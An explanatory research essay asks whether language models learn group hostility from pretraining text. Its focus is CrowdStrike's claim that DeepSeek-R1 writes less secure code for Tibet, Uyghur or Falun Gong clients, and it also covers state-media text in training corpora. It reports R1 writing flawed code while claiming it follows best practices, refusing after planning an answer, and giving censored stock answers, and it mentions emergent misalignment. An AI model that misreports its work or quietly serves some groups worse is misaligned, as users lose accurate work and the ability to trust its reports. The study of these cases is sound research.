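# Can Language Models Learn Hostility Toward Groups from Pretraining Text Alone?

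## What it would mean for a model to learn hostility from its training text

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting vast amounts of text written by people. Much of that text disparages someone, as in forum threads, wartime newspapers, partisan commentary, and government-scripted news. Models pick up some of this, and researchers have measured the result for years as bias. It is harder to determine whether the same process can go further and lead a model to treat a group of people as an enemy without anyone intending it.

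In the simplest case, a model that has learned hostility toward a group from its training text might do worse work for that group. Suppose two users ask the same model to write a website where members can pay their dues. One says nothing about the client, and the other says the client is an organisation run by a group that much of the training text describes with contempt. Both programs run, but the second stores passwords without any protection. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, though others dispute the finding.

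The effect is hard to find with more ordinary groups. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models a large set of programming puzzles and varied only the description of the developer asking for help, using 18 versions that differed in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct slightly less often when a description was present (by 1.54 percentage points on average), while GPT-OSS-120B's were correct more often. Security flaws showed no pattern by the type of person described. This doesn't settle the case of the two websites, because nationality differs from membership of a banned religious movement, but it is a reason not to assume that any mention of a person's identity will make a model's code worse.

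### How a model comes to be

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first and larger stage, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text, the corpus, and at every point predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or fair. The result is a base model, which will continue any document in whatever manner its opening suggests.

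Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining and turns the base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model is trained on example requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using a model that has been through both pretraining and post-training. The main practical difficulty in this subject is that bad behaviour in a finished assistant could have come from either stage.

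A persona is a type of speaker or character that a model has learned from text and can write as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it by what stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but someone who knows the persona and the situation can predict what comes next, so learning personas helps a model predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

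### Why prediction copies a slant

Take an invented corpus with two groups, A and B, that come up about equally often. Of the sentences about A, 40% continue with something negative; of the sentences about B, 10% do. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model only has to predict "negative" or "not negative". Its penalty, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually followed. If the true share of negative sentences is p and the model predicts q, the average loss is

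L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = p. The model does best by predicting exactly the share in the corpus.

For group A that means predicting 40%, at a loss of about 0.673 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A model that ignored the difference between the groups and used the pooled figure of 25% would have a loss of 0.727 on A, and one that applied B's 10% to A would have a loss of 0.984. For B the loss is 0.325 at the true 10% and 0.398 at the pooled 25%. Averaged over both groups, telling them apart lowers the loss by roughly 0.06 nats per sentence. The reduction is small, but it recurs whenever either group comes up, and pretraining consists of finding reductions like it. The model can learn the difference this way without anyone wanting it to be harsh about A. It is also fair to say that a model which has learned the 40% has an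 accurate estimate of what people write rather than an opinion of A.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that real models should behave like this, because pretraining will probably have already found any simple adjustment to the probabilities that would lower the loss. In their question-answering experiments, they asked a model each question many times and measured its confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer, whatever the wording. Base models that answered directly were right about as often as that share implied, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the match. Applying these results to sentences about people is an inference, though a natural one. It suggests that the 40% applies to the base model, and that the assistant built from it may be milder or harsher.

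Real corpora portray some groups negatively more often than others. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, sorted sentences from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pretraining corpora, by whether they put a group in a positive, neutral or negative light. Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20%, which doesn't follow the usual lines of prejudice. The count includes sentences such as a news report of an assault by three white men, which a reporter can write without disliking anyone. A corpus can therefore be slanted against a group even if few of the people who wrote it are hostile.

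Udagawa and colleagues measured the slant of their text but didn't train a model on it, so they couldn't show its effect. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the stance of three open models' training data on eight policy issues, from migration to welfare. They then tested the models with statements on the same issues and found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances of the data and the models. Most of the base models already showed this match. But this is still a correlation, over only eight issues. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* because they changed the training text. Training existing models further on partisan tweets made their sentences about "them" much more hostile, and taking the hostile tweets out beforehand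 removed most of the change.

### From hostile sentences to worse work

There is a good explanation of how a model comes to write hostile things about group A, but it does not explain the website with the unprotected passwords.

The 40% figure describes what follows the group's name in prose. For a model to learn to write worse code for some clients in the same way, its corpus would need many programs that name the client and are visibly worse for some clients than for others. Very few documents are like that. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier observation that the datasets for training code generation consist mostly of problems about algorithms and data structures, which seldom mention people.

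The related "bias transfer hypothesis" is that associations from pretraining carry over into a model's performance on tasks. Older studies mostly found that they did not, at least in the smaller, fine-tuned models of the time. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that they did when the user simply prompts the model. Their task was to decide which of two workers a pronoun refers to. Across 40 occupations, the lean towards "he" or "she" in the model's raw next-token probabilities correlated at 0.94 or above with the lean in its prompted answers. For nationality, in a different task, the correlation could be as low as 0.42. They make no causal claim. The association can supply the answer in the pronoun task because the pronoun is part of the question, but it can't supply the answer to a request for a payment page.

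Something else has to bridge the gap, and there are three candidates.

One way a model could learn hostility is by inferring an author who dislikes the group and then writing as that author would. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this kind of inference by training a small model on 10,000 unlabeled short documents, generated to represent three types of author with different and partly contradictory beliefs. The model's own documents fell into the three types in nearly equal shares (31%, 33% and 36%), as in the corpus, and its internal state after five tokens predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy. Large models don't separate authors this cleanly, but they do learn to represent malicious characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for an "evil" persona in an open model by comparing its internal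 activity when it wrote as a malicious character and as a harmless one. Adding the difference back in made the model's other writing more malicious. A working version could be extracted 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and versions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training only on third-person stories about people was enough to transfer traits from the characters to the assistant.

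The weak point is the link to a particular group. The "evil" in that experiment is a readiness to harm people in general, and mentioning a group doesn't trigger it. A request for help on behalf of a group is also poor evidence that the helper despises it, since people who despise a group mostly don't build websites for it. The model would have to infer a rather unusual character, a programmer who takes the job and quietly does it badly.

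Another possible explanation involves no hostility. Documents that mention the group may contain poorer work because its sites are old or because volunteers built them. Code models do match the quality of the code around them. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, to complete a database function, and 6 of its 25 valid suggestions had a security hole. That changed to 0 of 18 when they placed a secure function just above, and to 17 of 18 when the function above was insecure. A group's name could be a weaker cue of the same kind. This is a guess about the training text that a researcher could check by counting.

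The last candidate explanation is interference from refusal. Models that learn to refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones that resemble them, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) shows that these refusals become less frequent as the wording moves further from the original. If a developer has trained a model to refuse a political topic, and that topic appears in a request for code, the model might neither refuse nor do the job properly. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) provides evidence against this. Across 26 models, post-training raised the refusal rate on the most sensitive questions about culture, but the answers the models still gave were more accurate than those of base models, with an average score of about 0.66 after instruction tuning against 0.48 before. Refusal seemed to block some answers without making the rest worse, though whether this holds for code is an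 open question. If interference does explain the behaviour in some cases, the behaviour in those cases comes from post-training rather than from pretraining text alone.

### Four levels of hostility

"Hostile" covers very different things here, and a finding about one is easily taken for a finding about another.

| Level | What the model does | In the case of the two websites |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Links a group with good or bad attributes | Gives words like "dangerous" a higher probability after the group's name |
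| Hostile text | Writes negative things about a group without a request for them | Adds an insulting remark about the client |
| Worse treatment | Judges a group more harshly, or helps it less, on the same task | Delivers the less secure program |
| Knowing harm | Works against a group while representing that this is against the user's wishes | Leaves the hole in while representing that the user wants a secure site |

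The levels are ordered by seriousness, but a level doesn't always require the one before it. For example, a model that has picked up poor code from a group's old websites would treat that group worse without linking it to anything bad. Only knowing harm is an adversarial attitude in the full sense, and no amount of bad output can establish it. Researchers would have to find the representation, in the model's internal activity or in the reasoning it writes before answering, and show that it affects what the model does.

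### Four places it could come from

If the second user's program really does look worse, the cause may be what the pretraining text contains about the group, and in what proportions. Or it may be deliberate post-training, where someone taught the model to handle the group or the topic differently. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives DeepSeek-R1's refusals and party-line answers on Chinese politics as an example of behaviour that depends on post-training and on how the company runs its app.

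Or the effects of post-training may have spread further than the developer intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many other situations.

The remaining possibility is a flaw in the test. The two requests may differ in more than the group they name, the grader may be unreliable, or the sample may be too small. Pearce and colleagues reworded a comment in their database task without changing its meaning, and insecure suggestions rose from 6 of 25 to 10 of 25. If the change had been to the name of an ethnic group, the same result would have looked like prejudice.

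"Without deliberate training" rules out cases where a developer writes, selects or rewards examples so that the model will treat a group worse. It does not rule out a developer who filters the corpus for quality and happens to drop most of a group's own newspapers, because that developer changed the corpus without any view about the group. A developer who trains a model to refuse a topic and gets insecure code as a side effect falls in between. The training was deliberate but the harm was accidental, so this case belongs under unintended spread.

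The phrase still allows for other people's intentions. A government that scripts the news may want its readers to hate somebody. The company that later collects that news with the rest of the web doesn't intend this, but its model learns from the text anyway. The company also can't count on training to discount the propaganda. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers were random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying the even split in the data. When the wrong answers all followed one consistent false rule, the preference for the right answer disappeared in most versions of the experiment. These were small models trained on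 mathematics, not newspaper archives, but a coordinated press is much more like the consistent rule than the random errors.

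## DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code for groups the Chinese government disfavours

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. DeepSeek also published the weights, the internal numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The coding tasks were unrelated to these subjects. This is probably the best-known claim that a language model does worse work for particular groups, but the published evidence for it is thin.

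### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. It kept the tasks fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. The plain version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". CrowdStrike then added a type of client, a place or group, or both. For example, the code might be "for a cybersecurity company" that was "based in Taiwan". This gave 121 settings, including the plain prompt. R1 attempted each task five times in each setting, producing 250 responses per setting and 30,250 in all. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model outside DeepSeek's app and online service so that their filters could not affect the results.

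A second language model graded the responses from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its grades, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses by hand. In 91% of them, the model had correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable.

With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, close to the 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system (software that runs machinery, such as in factories and power plants) based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%.

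CrowdStrike also describes two cases in detail. In one, it asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program with the plain prompt, but when the client was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. R1 still wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In the other case, R1 built a complete web app for a Uyghur community, with sign-up pages and an admin panel, but no working check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the admin panel. CrowdStrike repeated this several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, the app stored passwords with weak protection or none. Versions for a football fan club also had flaws, though CrowdStrike says they were much less severe. It gives no figures for the fan club, and it deliberately filled the Uyghur prompt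 with triggers that had already led to insecure code, so the comparison is more of an illustration than a controlled test.

### How much the 27.2% figure can support

CrowdStrike calls the rise from 19% to 27.2% an increase of "almost 50%". The relative increase is 43%, or about 8 more vulnerable programs per hundred. CrowdStrike says that several triggers had statistically significant effects but doesn't publish the tests, so the calculations below are this report's own. They treat each setting, including the plain prompt, as 250 independent responses.

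The usual way to compare two proportions is to divide the gap between them by the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With 23.1% as the average of the two rates, this gives

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2

CrowdStrike chose this example from the finished results, which included 120 settings to compare with the plain prompt. If it had picked these two settings in advance, the gap would be modest evidence of a real effect, because chance alone would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. With 120 comparisons, though, about two settings should look at least this much worse than the plain prompt even if none of the triggers had any effect. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest in common use for multiple comparisons, requires a z of about 3.5 here.

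The responses are not independent, either. A small change in wording can lead a model to choose a different design for a task, and all five attempts at that task may then share the same flaw. If this gave responses to the same prompt a correlation of 0.2, the 250 responses would carry about as much information as 140 independent ones, and z would fall to 1.6. But both settings use the same 50 tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and a task-by-task analysis could be more sensitive than this rough one. Gupta and colleagues found no pattern in security flaws by type of developer, yet for one of their models the number of flagged flaws ranged from 34 to 71 across descriptions, with 48 for the neutral prompt.

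The comparison has a more basic problem, because the plain prompt leaves out industrial control systems as well as Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes figures from the Washington Post's September 2025 coverage of the same research. When the prompt mentioned industrial control systems but no place or group, 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws. This is exactly 57 out of 250, and 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250, so the two figures very likely come from the same data. Nearly half of the rise therefore appears when the prompt mentions industrial control systems without Tibet.

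| Comparison | Vulnerable code | Gap in points | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt and control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Plain prompt and control system | 19% and 22.8% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Control system and control system in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Control system and control system for the Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | 19.3 | about 3.6 |

The third row is the fair test of whether mentioning Tibet has an effect, and its gap could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,500 responses on each side of the comparison.

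The result for the Islamic State is much stronger, even after allowing for refusals. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, and the 42.1% rate of vulnerable code can't be a share of 250 responses, because 105 would be 42.0% and 106 would be 42.4%. It does fit 40 out of 95, which is roughly the number of programs left after the refusals. The z in the table assumes this denominator. If so, the rate covers only the tasks R1 agreed to do. R1 may have refused simpler tasks more often, which would raise the share of vulnerable code even if the quality of its work didn't change.

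The Islamic State is also a poor example of a group that Beijing in particular disfavours, since nearly every government condemns it. Flaws nearly doubled only for the Islamic State. For Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan, the Post wrote that low-quality code was "somewhat more" likely, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* attributes nearly twice as many flaws to code for them too. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave a figure for control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

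CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer this. Its list contains 12 general types of client and 9 places or groups, counting "none" in each, along with 13 named organisations. Pairing every client type with every place or group gives 108 settings, and the named organisations bring the total to exactly 121. If CrowdStrike built the settings this way, 12 of them mention Tibet and account for 3,000 responses, and the same client types with no place or group account for another 3,000. Comparing these two sets would usually detect a gap of 3 points. The significant effects that CrowdStrike mentions may come from this comparison, but nobody else can tell without the figures.

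The judge's 9% error rate is another weak point, since it is about as large as the 8-point gap. Errors that fall equally on all settings would make a real gap look smaller, so the error rate doesn't necessarily count against CrowdStrike's finding. But errors could create a false gap if the judge rated code as less secure when it mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, for instance in the name of an app. The check covered 85 hand-scored responses across 121 settings, which is too few to rule this out.

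### A replication that found no effect

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the result in four ways. First they followed CrowdStrike's method as well as they could, using two of its prominent triggers, a control, and 20 tasks with five attempts at each. A language model graded the code from 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference. They then replaced the grades with yes-or-no questions suited to each task, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands into a form), and again saw no noticeable difference.

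Third, they tested whether R1 became worse at programming in general. They gave it puzzles from LiveCodeBench and problems they wrote in the style of SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real software. R1 solved them normally, even when the prompt described a company that wanted to spread Falun Gong's ideology and take over all its Chinese competitors. It started to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Finally, they tested the triggers on 282 items from CyberSecEval 4, a security test made by Meta and CrowdStrike. It grades code with static analysis, which searches for known kinds of flaw without using a language model as judge. They found no noticeable difference here either.

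Kroiz and Singh warn that their method may be at fault, because CrowdStrike left out many details and neither researcher has a background in security. Their first judge rated about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable with no trigger, against CrowdStrike's 19%, so the two teams weren't measuring the same thing. A commenter who read the responses agreed with the judge that the code was insecure. Kroiz and Singh counted any grade of 3 or more as vulnerable, and CrowdStrike may have used a higher threshold or easier tasks.

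Their samples were also too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 19% and 27.2% at the usual 5% threshold, each side needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410 responses.

With 20 tasks and five attempts at each, Kroiz and Singh had 100 responses on each side, which gave them about a 28% chance of detecting an effect the size of CrowdStrike's. Their baseline of 85% vulnerable code lowers that chance further because it leaves little room for an increase. The trigger in CrowdStrike's example multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by about 1.6, which would raise a rate of 85% only to 90%. Detecting that increase would take about 670 responses on each side. The CyberSecEval test had about a 64% chance of detecting the effect, if its baseline was near CrowdStrike's and each item counts once. CrowdStrike's own comparison, with 250 responses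 on each side, had about a 59% chance.

The failed replication doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding, but it does make a large effect less likely. If R1 had written flawed code for Falun Gong at twice the usual rate, as it seems to have done for the Islamic State, the 282 items should have revealed it. Small samples can also suggest an effect that disappears in larger ones. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models for differences in how they handled politically sensitive Chinese prompts and matched ordinary ones. A version of DeepSeek-V3 showed a gap of 75 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind, but a gap of −3 points with 32 of each.

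### Later tests

The closest later test is *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen. It covers four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen used CrowdStrike's system prompt with 27 triggers, including Tibet, Falun Gong, the Islamic State and, as harmless controls, a restaurant and a football fan club. This design is close to what the original study needed, but the published figures on code quality cover only one trigger, a US federal agency. With that trigger, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed flat for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

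The results are less consistent than one would expect if Chinese training produced worse code for Beijing's adversaries. The DeepSeek model hardly changed, and Kimi, also Chinese, performed best overall. The samples are also small. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs because of refusals. That would be fewer than eight programs for each combination of model and trigger if they were spread evenly over the five models and 27 triggers. The technical appendix also states that every Chinese company's model refused the China version of a set of paired tasks "in all cases", although the highest average refusal rate in its chart is 80%. Booz Allen concedes that it has no proof of intentional flaws but still recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models. It is not a neutral party, because it is a large government contractor.

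Two specialists who spoke to Fox News disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the political and institutional keywords in the prompts alone might change the output, and that the evidence couldn't support claims about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible, but he thought deliberate triggers implausible and the difference in security "probably not that large in practice". Heim's view seems a fair reading of the CrowdStrike result. A small effect on code for Tibet or Falun Gong is possible, but nobody has published evidence that establishes it.

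### The refusals are real

R1's refusals are much better established. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models in CrowdStrike's test almost always complied. That gap is too large to depend on a judge's ratings or the exact choice of statistical threshold. Refusing to write a program for one client but writing it for another is worse treatment, the third of the four levels of hostility, whatever the quality of the code.

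Before some of its refusals, R1's reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group", settled on focusing on the technical side and included a detailed plan, often with pieces of code. The answer that followed was only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike calls this refusal after planning an "intrinsic kill switch". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, on 99 heavily censored topics, R1's reasoning contained many relevant keywords that its answers left out.

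By contrast, R1 often responds to direct political questions without reasoning at all. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, after removing those that any of three other models treated as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the rest. Its reasoning section was empty for both kinds of response.

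DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 have the same base model, so they share their pretraining. Yet V3 censored only about 13% of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected. They kept only prompts that R1 had censored, which exaggerates the gap. But shared pretraining can't explain why the two models behave so differently, so most of R1's extra censorship must come from post-training.

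*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes a stage where this could have happened. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines. It used them to train a reward model, which scores responses, and used those scores in the last part of R1's reinforcement learning. CrowdStrike points out that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer there has an obvious reason to label some political answers unsafe. It is unknown whether DeepSeek also labelled any responses to coding requests for this reason. If it labelled only political discussion, R1's refusals to write code are an unintended generalisation from that training.

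CrowdStrike and Naseh and colleagues both ran R1 themselves, so the refusals must come from the weights rather than an external filter. However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western set of models, but the answers from a copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. Copies of a model can differ for unexpected reasons. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a version of a smaller R1 model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. It answered questions on all the sensitive topics, but a copy compressed by storing its weights at lower precision refused questions on 10 groups of those topics. If Kroiz and Singh used a hosted copy with altered behaviour, that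 might explain why R1 so rarely refused them.

DeepSeek's newer models still avoid these subjects. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests to help spread ordinary political claims, but with 18% of requests to help spread factually grounded criticism of China. When Booz Allen asked V4-Pro for a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, one refusal began with reasoning that the group "is banned in China" and that declining would be better.

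### Where worse code could come from

If the effect on code is real, it may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure programs for certain groups. Tom's Hardware reports that the safest code in the test was for American clients, which supports CrowdStrike's view because sabotage directed by Beijing would be unlikely to favour them.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment. In this explanation, DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the government's line, R1 came to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with bad things, and the association made its code worse whenever the names appeared. CrowdStrike offers this as a possibility and has no direct evidence for it. The explanation also depends more on the association than on the special training. A model could pick up the same association in pretraining from Chinese news and commentary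 that condemns Falun Gong, and every large corpus contains text condemning the Islamic State, the group with the clearest effect.

The Post's report included an explanation that involves no hostility. The training data may contain lower-quality code from places like Tibet, perhaps because programmers there had less experience. This fits the good results for American clients, but it is a weaker explanation for the Islamic State results, since R1's training data is unlikely to have contained much code for control systems run by the group.

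Interference from refusal fits that case better. In Booz Allen's test, MiniMax M2.5 showed how this might look. Its reasoning on a missile-telemetry task cited a rule against military assistance, but it wrote the program anyway, with six imports of software that didn't exist. R1 refused requests for the Islamic State most often, and also wrote the most flawed code for that group. If interference explains the flaws, Falun Gong should come close behind, because R1 refused 45% of requests for it, but the Post's "somewhat more" suggests that it didn't. R1 never flatly refused requests for Tibet, so interference would have to affect the code there without ever being strong enough to stop an answer.

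One of CrowdStrike's findings could separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. CrowdStrike tested both the full R1 and a smaller, distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama to imitate R1's responses. Meta, an American company, had already pretrained Llama. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the method as ordinary supervised training on R1's output, with about 800,000 samples for the Qwen-based models of the same family. According to CrowdStrike, the distilled Llama often had "even more extreme biases" than R1. If the original Llama doesn't write worse code for Tibet or Falun Gong, the distilled model must have learned to do so from R1's responses rather than from Meta's pretraining corpus.

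Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama and its distilled version on a range of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and the original answered where the distilled model refused. No such comparison exists for insecure code. One of the Western models in CrowdStrike's study also had 70 billion parameters and may have been the same Llama, but CrowdStrike doesn't name it or give its results with the triggers.

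A stronger effect in the distilled model could also mean the model is more fragile. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation from R1 made the underlying models less safe in general. A smaller model that has lost some of its safety training may write worse code after any distracting addition to its prompt. CrowdStrike gives no figures on whether harmless additions affected the distilled model less.

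Even with the missing comparison, the argument would explain only the distilled model's behaviour. R1 could have learned the same behaviour in its own pretraining and passed it on through its responses. Finding out where R1 learned it would require running the same prompts on other models built from the same base. DeepSeek has described a suitable one, R1-Zero, which was trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. If R1-Zero wrote worse code for Tibet than for an equally unfamiliar place, political post-training couldn't be the reason. CrowdStrike tested only finished assistants, so its results can't show which stage of training is responsible.

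There is also no evidence that R1 did harm knowingly. CrowdStrike read R1's reasoning for requests that R1 refused, and reports finding hesitation over policy but no plan to weaken a program. R1 falsely stated that the payment code followed best practices, but a model that had made mistakes unknowingly would write the same thing.

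## State-controlled media in training data

DeepSeek has to follow Chinese rules on what its models may say, which makes it hard to tell how much of R1's behaviour comes from its pretraining text. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic have no duty to please Beijing, so if their models favour the Chinese government, the training text is a more likely cause than the developer's wishes. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a bias and its source in six studies. It found that models are more favourable to governments that control their press, but didn't test whether models also become hostile to the people those governments oppose.

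Most of the work concerns state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, and its main case is China. It uses two collections of this text: 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, which an earlier study had attributed to scripts from the central authorities, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and distributes approved news.

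### How much of it is in the corpus

Study 1 searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, with nearly 190 million documents in Chinese. The search compared sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity of two documents is

similarity = s / √(a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of five-word sequences in each document and s is the number they share. Waight and colleagues counted a match at 0.2 or above, so two documents with 100 sequences each would have to share at least 20. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among those that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, they judged that 86% and 95% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

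About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-controlled media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. It was close to the overall rate for documents about football and the weather. A model learns what usually follows a leader's name from documents that contain the name, so state media can influence what the model says about that leader much more than 1.64% suggests.

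Waight and colleagues also point out that the matches outnumber documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little uneven, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matching documents share only some passages with a state article. The researchers think that crawlers collect scripted articles directly, but more often pick up official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every official site would therefore keep most of this text.

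Researchers have counted much less Russian material. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish in huge volume. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. One monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab expects that the pages "will almost certainly skew" answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. This could happen on an obscure subject with little other text, but the audit only counted pages and did not measure their effect on answers.

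### From the archive into the model

A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data, because developers filter the archive and remove duplicates. To test which pages did, DFRLab gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles and let it continue them. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article in which the Russian state outlet RT spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. But the model reproduced nothing from "Reliable Russian News", part of a Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most Pravda pages are newer than the model's training data, so the test couldn't cover them.

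Chance also affects what ends up in training data. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages from those sites.

Study 2 used a similar method on commercial models, whose training data is secret. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words most characteristic of state-coordinated media, and 993 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters needed changing to match the real text. GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

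A model that finishes phrases from Chinese state media is more likely to have memorized them than to have guessed them from the formulaic style of official Chinese. Waight and colleagues looked at how many different ways each ten-word opening continues in a sample of CulturaX, and found that continuations were harder to predict for openings from state media than for the others.

The researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Together, five models reproduced 37 different passages. Most concern official business, such as a message of condolence after the 2020 Beirut explosion, the launch of a cargo spacecraft and a cut in interest rates. One of the shorter memorised phrases is a hostile stock condemnation of officials who kept breaking party discipline after the 2012 party congress.

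In the tests of both this phrase and the RT article, the researchers supplied the beginning and the model only finished it, so neither counts as hostile text, the second of the four levels. Memorisation shows that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that a model is hostile.

### The experiment that changed the text

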